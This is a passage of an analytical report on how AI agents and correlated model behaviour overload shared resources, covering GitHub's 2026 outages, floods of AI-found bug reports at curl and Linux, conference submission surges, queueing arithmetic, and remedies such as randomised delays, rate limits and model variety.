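Jitter is a form of private randomness, so it works only if each client draws its own random number. An agent can undo some of the benefit by repeating the whole task after an error. If the client software tries three times and the agent calls it three times, the service receives nine requests. If a gateway in between also tries each request three times, the service receives 27.

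### GitHub's growth

GitHub, where developers store code and work on it together, has documented in detail the growing load that AI agents place on its service. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its existing scale. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) attributes the change mainly to agentic development, in which AI agents write, test and submit code. Agentic development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025. GitHub's availability report for May 2026 again attributes the service's rapid growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic work.

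GitHub is designing for thirty times its size, but the growth it has measured is smaller, though still large. Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to a post by Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, quoted in *GitHub Outage* (2026). These totals combine commits by people and agents, so the agents' share is GitHub's own judgment. GitHub also admits many engineering mistakes in its incident reports, though a company might prefer to blame its outages on demand.

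GitHub's parts also depend heavily on each other. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, can involve storage, permissions, search, notifications and databases. If one of these slows down, others can too.

### The outage of 9 February

In *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, GitHub traces the outage of 9 February 2026 to several decisions made over the preceding days. In early February, new versions of two popular client applications sent more than ten times as many read requests as before. The developers had not intended this, and the extra load appeared gradually as users updated.

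On Saturday 7 February, GitHub released a new AI model to some customers. To make it available to them quickly, engineers cut the refresh period of a cache of user settings from 12 hours to two. Low weekend traffic hid the effect. On Monday, the usual peak coincided with another model release and with many users updating their applications. The extra reads and writes overwhelmed a database that also handled logins, so services that needed logins failed too.

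A shorter refresh period can strain a system through both the number of writes and their timing. Suppose a cache holds settings for 4.32 million users. If the refreshes are spread evenly, a 12-hour period requires 100 writes per second and a two-hour period requires 600. If they all fall within the same minute, the system has to make 72,000 writes per second for that minute.

A change at GitHub caused many cache rewrites to happen simultaneously, according to its availability report for February 2026. Engineers ended the first part of the resulting outage by switching off one kind of rewrite and restarting some servers, but another source of rewrites caused a second part. The two parts lasted 2 hours and 43 minutes in total. GitHub then made the cache limit its own rate during bulk updates.

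The same cache failed again on 3 March, while engineers were installing a change meant to reduce its load. A bug made every user's settings expire, and the system recalculated and rewrote them all. At the peak, about 40% of requests to the website failed, according to GitHub's availability report for March 2026. In both cases GitHub's own software synchronised the work, regardless of what users were doing.

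### The outage of 17 August

The outage of 17 August lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. It began with a new peak in traffic, according to GitHub's incident report. A helper program that carries network traffic for one of the services reached its limit. An automatic scaling rule should have added capacity, but it monitored only the main service. Requests backed up until four load balancers, the machines that distribute requests among servers, were saturated. Retries from GitHub's own gateways then added to the load. About 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak, and about half of some kinds of download.

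Engineers moved some traffic from the central United States to Northern Virginia. Slow replies from one internal address there exposed a bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Each time the editor failed to get an access token for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, it could send many more requests. Traffic to the token service rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000.

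Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service didn't fully recover until 21:02. To stop the retries, engineers made the gateways send fewer of them and blocked token requests at the load balancers. They then let traffic back in one site at a time. The incident fits the pattern of a metastable failure because a trigger started the overload, retries sustained it, and recovery required reducing the load.

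In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Fedorov attributes the outage to a lack of capacity and denies that any code or configuration change caused it. The incident report gives a misconfigured scaling rule as the cause. Both accounts can be right if the rule was already wrong before that day and the traffic peak exposed it.

Of these incidents, the VS Code bug comes closest to many identical copies overloading one resource. The copies shared the editor's retry code, not a language model's weights. A developer can correct that code in an update, which supports the view that the owner of a bad shared rule can fix it. However, the fix reaches users only as they update.

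GitHub's availability report for August 2026 describes two other large overloads that month. On 6 August, a routine update briefly took some servers out of use, and their traffic overloaded the rest. The machines that run automated jobs then kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already withdrawn, which prolonged the outage to more than ten hours. On 26 August, a burst of events during a daily peak saturated a database. Engineers limited incoming work by hand, at first too loosely, and then raised the limit in small steps. GitHub plans to make this protection automatic.

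### Incidents since August

GitHub's incident count has not risen steadily with its traffic. The company reported nine incidents in May, eight in July and five in August. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two in September, and GitHub's report for October 2026 listed eight. The count is a poor measure of strain because an incident may last anywhere from less than an hour to all day, and because GitHub promised in April to report small incidents as well as large ones.

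Disruptions continued on 11 November, when GitHub reported a critical incident affecting Copilot and Actions, its service for running automated jobs such as software tests. It began at 20:48 UTC and GitHub had it under control 19 minutes later, according to the timeline in APIStatus.watch's *GitHub outage* (2026). The notices from that evening don't include a cause. Pingoru's *Disruption with some GitHub services* (2026) lists further minor incidents up to 25 November, including reduced availability of individual AI models in Copilot.

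### Did agents act in unison?

None of GitHub's explanations for these outages involves agents running the same model and sending requests at the same moment. Agents may have contributed through volume alone. Even requests spread evenly over time would have used up spare capacity and left GitHub more exposed to a faulty cache or a retry bug.

Scheduled jobs provide better evidence of bunching. On 20 January 2026, a change in the load from scheduled jobs in GitHub Actions saturated a system that other jobs also needed. At the peak, this delayed about 23% of job runs by an average of 11 minutes, according to *Incident History*, a copy of GitHub's status log. The log entry doesn't show who or what set the schedules, and people also tend to choose round times.

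Agents could make this bunching worse. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one model often give the same answer to a simple request. So if users ask their agents to set up a daily job without naming a time, many copies may choose the same time.

The same tendency may lead coding agents to choose the same packages, the ready-made code that developers add to their programs. This is unlikely to overload the download servers, since an operator can easily store copies of a popular file in many places. The greater danger is that the programs would share a weakness, as T-cytoplasm corn did. Agents could still overload a small website if they all consulted it for instructions.

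AI crawlers, which collect web pages to train models or answer questions, can all visit the same site even if they use different models, because their owners want the same text. Suppose ten companies each fetch all of a site's one million pages once a month, which adds up to about four requests per second. If people make one request per second, the site needs about five times the capacity it needed before.

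Crawlers can also put more load on a site per request than people do. People mostly read popular pages, which a cache can supply, while crawlers also collect rarely read pages. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the site receives 3,000 requests per second. Another 300 per second from crawlers, for pages outside the cache, would add only 10% to the traffic but use the database's entire capacity.

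Crawlers may have added to the load in two GitHub incidents. GitHub reported that "scraping attacks" on download addresses made recovery from its August outage harder. Pingoru's *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026) records another incident on 9 November. Neither source shows who sent the requests, so they could have come from AI companies, other data collectors or, in November, ordinary visitors who hadn't logged in.

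### Logs that could settle the question

An operator could test for synchrony with a log of each request's time and the model behind it. Suppose 100,000 agents run on one model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a request in any second. The service receives an average of 100 requests per second. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation of that count is about 10. If the measured standard deviation is 30, the variance is nine times as large, and the average correlation between any two agents is about 0.00008.

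Working hours and shared news can also cause such a correlation, so the operator would still have to compare agents on the same model with agents on different models at the same times of day.

A model update provides a stronger test. If a developer replaces one model on a known date, and its agents' busiest minute moves from 9:00 to 9:05 while agents on other models keep their old pattern, the model is the likely cause. If the peak stays at 9:00, the cause is more likely to be the users' instructions, the clock or the client software. The test is more convincing if the developer updates a randomly chosen half of the agents first, because both halves then receive the same news on the same day.

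The log also has to record the client software version and mark which requests are retries. In February, GitHub released new models within days of the client updates that multiplied its read traffic. If the log had labelled requests only by model, engineers could have blamed a new model for load that the client applications caused.

GitHub is well placed to run these tests on Copilot because users can choose among models and GitHub already tracks failures for each one. When a provider's fault disrupted the model Kimi K3 on 27 August, GitHub could tell that requests to other models still worked. To test agents that other companies run, GitHub would need those agents to declare which model they use.

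Operators can also test for bunching when a single model has an outage. If the model's agents normally send 20% of all requests, but the nine o'clock peak falls by 60% during the outage, those agents were bunching at that time. To rule out a shared schedule as the cause, the operator would still have to compare them with agents that do the same kind of work on other models.

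## Load on courts, journals and other staffed institutions

GitHub can build more capacity when agents send it more code, though not always in time. Courts, journals and teams of volunteer programmers can't expand as easily, because they need experts to review what they receive, and training a judge or a mathematician takes many years.

Writing a legal claim, a research paper or a report of a security flaw used to take hours or months, so most people sent few of them. This limited the load on the people who had to read them. AI agents remove much of the work of writing, but reading takes as much work as before. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the free software curl, quotes an example from Contrast Security in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315, or about nine cents for each of its 3,560 findings.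 At half an hour per finding, checking them all would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, or about $36 each.

### How delay grows

Suppose a reviewer can decide one case per working day on average and takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random times, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, with μ for the number of cases the reviewer can decide per day and λ for the number that arrive,

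average time from arrival to decision = 1/(μ − λ) days.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the same number of cases arrive ten at a time:

| Arrivals as a share of capacity | Cases arrive one by one | Cases arrive in batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 11 days |
| 80% | 5 days | 28 days |
| 95% | 20 days | 110 days |
| 105% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

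Raising arrivals from 80% to 95% of capacity, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the wait. Delays build up even below capacity because the reviewer can't use a quiet day to decide cases that haven't arrived yet. At 105%, the backlog grows in the long run by one case every 20 working days.

Batches of k cases multiply the average time by (k + 1)/2, so agents that all file on the same day could cause long delays without filing more cases overall. But batches may be easier to handle than one would expect from the table, because if ten cases raise the same question and the reviewer notices, one decision may settle them all.

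The reviewer's speed is also fixed in the model. Real reviewers can work late for a while or read less carefully, so overload may worsen their decisions before it causes longer delays.

### Twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. On 3 November 2026, the day after the deadline for the 2027 edition, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers.

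The program committee, which selects the papers, had expected growth and tried to limit it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee worried mainly that AI makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem. It therefore limited each author to five papers and required a video of an author explaining the work. Any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower than 1,665.

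If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but they mostly come from the same small field, and its other conferences are growing too. Submissions to SODA rose by 50% in a year and those to ITCS by 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

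AI probably caused much of this growth, but the counts can't show how much. STOC 2027 is also part of a larger gathering of computing conferences, which may have attracted some authors.

The figures count submissions but don't measure how similar they are. Similar model output could contribute to the volume if many people asked the same model to solve the same famous problem and submitted nearly identical proofs. Authors now have to post their submissions publicly, so anyone could count how many prove the same theorem. The committee could check such papers together, though it would then have to decide who deserves the credit.

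### From false reports to accurate ones

The curl project, whose data transfer software has billions of installations, has kept a detailed public record of this kind of load. In September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports of possible vulnerabilities a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Assessing a report usually occupied more than one person, for anything from hours to several days.

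Many early AI-written security reports to the curl project were made up. Stenberg's slides describe one that cited a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but that the project received hundreds of accurate ones within a few months. He believes AI was involved in all of them.

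Stenberg (2026) recorded in *Daniel's week* that the team received about ten reports a day for several days in October, about twenty times the rate of a year earlier. If each report took one person a full day, the project would have needed ten people doing nothing else. Better reports can take longer to assess because the team can't dismiss them at a glance.

On 5 November, curl received 45 more findings in a single email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in free software. curl had asked to join the service. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged five of the findings to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

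The scanner was therefore good at finding faults but poor at judging their severity. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the vulnerabilities it claimed, compared with an average of about 43% in other reports earlier in the year. Part of the gap comes from curl's decision to be stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability.

Stenberg entered the findings into the project's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team, a manual form of rate limiting. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the reported bugs still needed fixing, and the team had not yet looked at another 23 that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs.

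This batch came from one sender, so it isn't a case of many agents acting alike. But Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't enrolled, other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

### The same bug on the same day

The Linux kernel's guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, says that bugs found with AI regularly reach the security team from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that the private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware reported that he blamed duplicate reports from people running the same AI tools on the same code. Stenberg's slides mention the same cause of duplicates at curl.

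This is the best evidence that identical agent behaviour adds to the load on a staffed institution, but it rests on the developers' experience, without counts. The guide also doesn't record which models the researchers used, and different models might find the same bugs because those bugs are the easiest to find.

Shared signals also contribute to the load. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, each time curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers immediately give the announcement to their AI tools and look for similar mistakes. The resulting reports would arrive together even if every researcher used a different model.

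Duplicate reports take less time to handle than the same number of unrelated reports if the team can recognise them. Suppose ten reports describe four different bugs, a full assessment takes four hours, and spotting a duplicate takes 15 minutes. The team needs 17.5 hours, compared with 40 for ten different bugs. One report of each bug would have taken 16 hours, so the six duplicates add 1.5 hours of work and no new information.

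Private reporting makes duplicates more common because researchers can't see what others have already sent. The Linux guide now tells researchers to treat any bug they found with AI as public but to withhold the program or steps that trigger it. Secrecy protects users less when several people have found the same bug on the same day.

The guide also asks researchers to have their AI assistant read the guide and the kernel's description of what counts as a security threat, then confirm that the bug exists in the current version and write a fix. This gives the agents a common rule, written by the owner of the shared resource instead of the developer of the model. It could remove many invalid reports before a person reads them, but two agents that follow it can still report the same bug.

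Slow replies may also add to the load. The guide suggests whom to include when resending a message that has gone unanswered for a week. A person may forget to resend it, but an agent could do so every time, much as client software retries a failed request.

### Courts, consultations and job applications

Courts have fewer ways to limit their load than a conference or a software project. They can't cap the number of valid claims a person brings. Lawyers' fees have kept many people from bringing claims, including good ones, so a rise in filings by people without lawyers could mean both better access to justice and longer delays.

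If agents advise those people, they might all choose the same court. Suppose two equal courts each receive half the cases they can handle, and both decide a case in two days on average, as in the table. If every agent chooses the first court, its load rises to 100% of capacity and its backlog never levels off, while the second court receives no cases. The agents might also all use the same argument. That could save work, because a ruling on one case may decide the rest, although the people on the other side may still have to answer every claim. These predictions are based on how copies behave in experiments, and confirming them would require court records.

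In a public consultation, an official who receives the same form letter from a thousand people can read it once and count the copies. If each person's agent writes a new version of the same argument, the official may have to read all thousand to find that the rest add nothing to the first. Drawing each answer at random spreads agents across servers, but it would not help here because more varied wording makes the official's work harder.

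Employers find it harder to rank applicants whose cover letters are similar. When the same few models polish every letter, an employer who used to judge applicants partly by their letters learns little from them and may have to interview more people. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, employers lost out by sharing a tool, whereas here the applicants share one. Bommasani found that shared screening systems may also add to the number of applications.

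### Limits and who pays for them

The simplest response is to cap how much each person can submit. In October, curl cut the number of code changes each contributor can have awaiting review to two. ICLR allows each author 20 papers, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in its field. That rule restricts newcomers, so a student with two good papers may be able to submit only one. STOC limits every author to five papers, though authors can ask its chair for an exception. Neither conference limits the number of authors, so these caps do little when thousands of people each submit one paper.

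Caps also depend on being able to identify who is submitting. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, according to a report on one of his talks by LWN, a Linux news site. Stricter identity checks would make bans more effective but would disadvantage people who have good reasons to report a flaw anonymously.

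A fee would deter mass submissions without requiring an identity check. At one dollar per report, sending all 3,560 findings from the scan described earlier would cost more than ten times as much as producing them. A volunteer with one serious vulnerability would pay only a dollar, but might not bother to set up a payment. In a court, even a small fee can keep out a poor person with a good claim. The court can waive the fee, but reviewing waiver requests also takes staff time.

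STOC's video requirement demands effort from authors instead of money. Its *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would last almost 700 hours in total if there were 1,665 of 25 minutes each. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This could count against an author who understands the work but struggles to present it in English.

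Since 26 October, the curl project has handled all but the most serious reports in public, so that anyone can help assess a claim or suggest a fix. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so he limited the change to minor flaws, which make up more than 90% of reports.

### The same AI on both sides of the desk

AI could also increase reviewing capacity. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) argues that AI tools can make reviewing faster and better. STOC allows its reviewers to use language models if the authors consent, but the reviewers remain responsible for the decision.

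Automated feedback would help less if authors and reviewers shared one tool. For 2026, STOC offered authors automated feedback before submission from a tool based on Google's Gemini, and did not pass the results to the committee. For 2027, it is exploring private tools for authors before submission and for reviewers afterwards.

Suppose authors and reviewers use different tools, each of which independently misses one serious error in ten. Of 1,000 papers that start with a serious error, authors fix 900, and the reviewers' tool catches 90 of the remaining 100 and misses 10. If both sides use the same tool and it always misses the same errors, it misses all 100. It may also report no problems in those papers, which could persuade a busy reviewer to check them less carefully. The fraud detectors in Reid and colleagues' example failed in the same way.

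## Variety, randomness and capacity as remedies

If authors and reviewers miss the same errors because they share a tool, an obvious remedy is for them to use different ones. This could also help with overloaded servers and markets, but only if different models make different choices.

### How much do different models differ?

Gradient Institute cited *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 language models. Wrong answers matched 60% of the time on Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models. They matched 42% of the time on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, compared with 13% for random guesses.

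On Helm, two models from the same developer matched only about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different developers, so choosing another developer made little difference. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added nearly 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5.

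Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the 20 rankings were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. Variety therefore removed much of the overlap, but the firms' choices were still far from independent.

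Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement comes from the models rather than the questions, since two unrelated students will both fail a hard question and both pass an easy one. When the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the measured correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But their method also found almost no correlation among OpenAI's models when it compared them only with each other, because it counted any question they all got wrong as difficult. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other developers' models. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

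A server's owner can measure the strain without knowing whether requests coincide because of the task or the models, since they overload the server either way. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing half of the models with different ones won't spread the load if any competent model would choose the same option.

### The effective number of agents

One way to express what correlation costs is the effective number of agents. This is the number of independent agents whose average choice would vary as much as the average choice of N correlated ones:

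effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two agents. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average.

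The formula also applies to load. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 99, so the total load varies as much as it would if 99 independent agents each sent about 101 requests at a time. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the effective number doesn't determine how a group's total crosses a threshold. Two groups with the same effective number can therefore overload a service at different rates.

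*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to compare ways of making agents differ. Ten copies of a small Llama model counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies counted as no more. Ten agents with the correlation measured between different models would count as about 2.2.

Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, achieved almost as much, with an effective number of 2.05 and no detectable loss of accuracy. Running the copies at a range of temperatures reduced correlation by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. These correlations are between errors on quiz questions, so they partly reflect question difficulty and may not match correlations between requests to a server.

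Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer that skipped it to make copies more varied might get a worse model.

### Seven agents and six capacities

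Varied models can even increase overload, according to Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve between one and six of them per round. The agents run on six small language models from three families.

Each round, an agent's model reads how many agents made requests in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Software adds up the probabilities the model gives to every number within capacity. The total, f, is the forecast chance that the resource will have room. The agent then makes a request with probability

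pf + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Here p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, while one with p = 0 does the opposite. Agents that request a unit gain a point if there is room and lose one if there isn't. Agents that stay away lose a point if there is room and gain one if there isn't.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Do agents adjust their dispositions? | Do agents form groups? |
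|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Varied | No | No |
| 4 | Varied | Yes | No |
| 5 | Varied | Yes | Yes |

He calculated the results for Levels 1 and 2, and ran Levels 3 to 5 twenty times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run. When the resource could serve fewer than half of the agents, Level 1 overloaded it least often and Level 2 most often. The five levels performed about equally when it could serve exactly half. When it could serve more than about 60%, Levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it.

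Johnson attributes the results to the size of the blocs that act together. At Level 1 the agents decide independently, so large blocs form only by chance. At Level 2 they are identical and learn from the same results, so all seven can act together. Level 5 agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. A group of three exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four. Under scarcity, Level 5 agents caused less overload than Level 4 agents because this split prevented larger blocs from forming.

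### What Level 1 really is

In Johnson's calculation for Level 1, each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. Although he describes Level 1 as identical language models, the calculation doesn't use a model's predictions. Instead, a programmer has supplied each agent with private randomness, using two numbers that the agents don't know. Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations "run identical cheap firmware" works only if the firmware contains the random draw and the right probability.

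His measure also counts how often overload happens but not how large it is. For seven agents, the next table compares Level 1 with two other rules, on the assumption that an overloaded resource still serves as many agents as it can.

| Rule | Capacity 2: rounds overloaded | Capacity 2: units served per round | Capacity 5: rounds overloaded | Capacity 5: units served per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
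| Independent draws at C/N (Level 1) | 32% | 1.54 | 36% | 4.54 |
| All seven act together, at C/N | 29% | 0.57 | 71% | 3.57 |
| Independent fair coins | 77% | 1.93 | 6% | 3.43 |

With a capacity of two, agents that always act together overload the resource slightly less often than independent agents, so they would rank higher on Johnson's measure. But they get little more than a third as much from the resource. When they overload it, five agents get nothing, compared with an average of 1.4 when independent agents overload it. If an overloaded resource served nobody, independent agents would get 0.90 units per round and agents that act together would get none.

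The fair-coin agents suggest a simpler explanation for why the ranking changes at about half. They are not varied and don't learn or form groups, but they do worse than Level 1 at capacities up to three and better at four or more. Their average demand is always 3.5, which is too high for a small capacity and leaves much of a large one unused. Johnson reports that average demand at Level 5 also stays at about three or four when capacity is plentiful, so some of the low overload there comes from agents making too few requests.

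Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit" when the resource is scarcest. With a capacity of one, Level 5 overloaded it in about 92% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time. An agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away, so these agents won without receiving anything in at least three quarters of rounds.

Mori and Johnson tested larger commercial models in groups of three or four and found overload in 72.5% of rounds with the more capable models and 53.8% with the less capable ones. Independent draws at C/N would have caused overload in 26% to 31% of rounds. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so the gap between them is weak evidence about capability. The comparison with random draws is more informative, and both sets had more overload than those draws would have caused. Mori and Johnson suggest letting language models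 do the high-level reasoning while a random draw decides the final action.

### When identical learners stay identical

*The Symmetry Trap*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about identical agents. It studies games in which each agent does best by choosing differently from the others. It proves that agents stay identical if they share a design and starting point and learn by gradually adjusting the probability of each choice. They all end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, an equilibrium that is often worse for them than taking different roles.

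Suppose two agents share one charger and each requests it with probability one half. In half of all rounds, exactly one of them requests it. If one agent took the odd rounds and the other the even rounds, the charger would always serve one of them. But two identical learners can't settle into those roles, much as Angluin's identical machines can't elect a leader. Karuturi and colleagues also find that a small difference in design doesn't solve this problem, and they calculate how large the difference has to be. Their experiments with simple learning agents, language models and simulated competing firms support the theory.

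The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they compare random choice with different alternatives. Johnson finds that independent random choice does better under scarcity than groups that coordinate badly, while Karuturi and colleagues find that it does worse than a good division of roles. For seven agents and a capacity of two, a rota that admits two agents per round would serve 2 units without any overload, while Level 1 serves 1.54 and overloads the resource a third of the time. But someone has to assign the turns, which different models won't do by themselves.

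### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private random numbers in code | Separate draws and a probability that suits the capacity | Uneven splits by chance | Developers, product companies, regulators |
| Staggered schedules | Tasks that can wait | Later results | Developers, device makers, regulators |
| Central allocation | A dispatcher that knows the demand and can direct the agents | Less user control and dependence on one system | The resource's owner |
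| Prices | Users who can pay and agents that respond | Exclusion of poorer users and possible new peaks | The resource's owner |
| Rate limits | A way to count requests and identify senders | Rejected requests, some of them urgent | The resource's owner, regulators |
| More capacity | Money and time | Capacity that is idle between peaks | The resource's owner |
| Varied models | Good models that respond differently | More testing and sometimes weaker models | Product companies, large customers, regulators |

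Private random numbers brought groups of some models close to independent choice in the earlier experiments, and they are very easy to supply. But in Johnson's baseline, if the number of agents doubles from seven to fourteen and each keeps its old probability of 2/7, the share of overloaded rounds rises from 32% to 81%. Someone therefore has to update the agents' rule as agents arrive and capacity changes.

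Using different models reduces the swings in load much less. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If load behaved the same way, splitting a large population of agents equally among four models would reduce the swings by about 17%, and an unlimited number of models would reduce them by 24%. Variety helps more against a shared weakness, as in the rice mixtures.

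In *The Flattening*, Hatmi (2026) also estimates a modest benefit from variety. In a simulation of companies that use AI, distributing the systems across vendors and levels of the organisation cut worst-case exposure by about 15%. Requiring employees to form their own judgment before consulting the AI had a larger effect but took months of changes to how people worked, whereas changing vendors took weeks.

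### A random delay required by law

Electric-car chargers in Britain already have to use private randomness. The UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes the rate. The charger draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. Owners can cancel a delay, and the charger skips it if another system has already applied one or if the charger is adjusting its power as a service to the grid.

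The rule doesn't require chargers to communicate with each other or manufacturers to share their plans. Because it applies to every manufacturer, none loses customers by making its chargers wait. In December 2025, the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed extending the requirement to heat pumps and home batteries where there is "a risk of herding". The Office for Product Safety and Standards would enforce it.

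Random delays of up to ten minutes spread out a jump in load but may not lower the peak. Suppose a million cars each draw 7 kilowatts and all start charging at midnight. Without delays, demand jumps by 7,000 megawatts at once. With them, it rises by about 12 megawatts per second, which gives power stations time to respond. But if each car needs three hours, they are all charging by ten past midnight and demand still reaches 7,000 megawatts. Halving the peak would require spreading the starts over six hours.

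A ten-minute delay would almost eliminate the peak if each AI agent sends a web request lasting a fraction of a second, but if each occupies a server for three hours, the delay would help no more than it does with cars. A similar rule for agents would also have to account for overrides. A car owner might rarely cancel the delay, but an agent whose user asks for the earliest possible appointment could cancel it every time.

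### Cheap hours and managed charging

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also reports a field experiment that compared prices with central allocation. The researchers randomly divided the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, into three groups. One group received 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during off-peak hours. Another received the same rate for all home charging but let software choose the times, as long as each car was ready by its owner's departure time. The third was a control group.

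Few homes in the area had electric cars, so the researchers created "virtual transformers". Each one combined the charging of ten cars with typical household demand and had a limit on the total. The cheap hours moved charging out of the evening peak as intended, but so many cars then charged at once that off-peak overloads were more than double the number of peak overloads before the experiment. Managed charging reduced peak overloads without increasing off-peak ones.

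Owners who stayed in the managed group overrode the software less than 1% of the time. But 20 of the group's 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the cheap-hours group. Software problems, particularly with Teslas, explain some of these departures, and some owners may have disliked giving up control. The experiment shows that giving everyone the same price can concentrate load even when people own different cars and make their own choices.

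*Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) describes a simulation from South Australia in which every household had an electric car and started charging when the cheap rate began. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with five under a flat price. Staggering the start times avoided the overloads. In another simulation, charging scheduled for the lowest price loaded transformers to 253% of their rating, compared with 112% when cars started at random times.

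Staggering the load can also delay the purchase of a larger transformer. Bailey and colleagues note that a transformer, like the online service in the earlier example, needs more capacity when users' demands are more correlated.

### Limits that act quickly enough

Rate limits can protect a resource without changes to the agents, but they have to act before the damage is done. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market in which 400 AI agents read one fake headline. Each agent sold everything it held in a single order, and the market crashed in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. Automatic halts that didn't wait for a language model, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, prevented the crash.

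Wang and Saxena found no such halt in any of the 15 published trading designs they examined. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model. A broker or regulator could require both controls without choosing the models. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents at registered brokers.

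### Why one developer may not act

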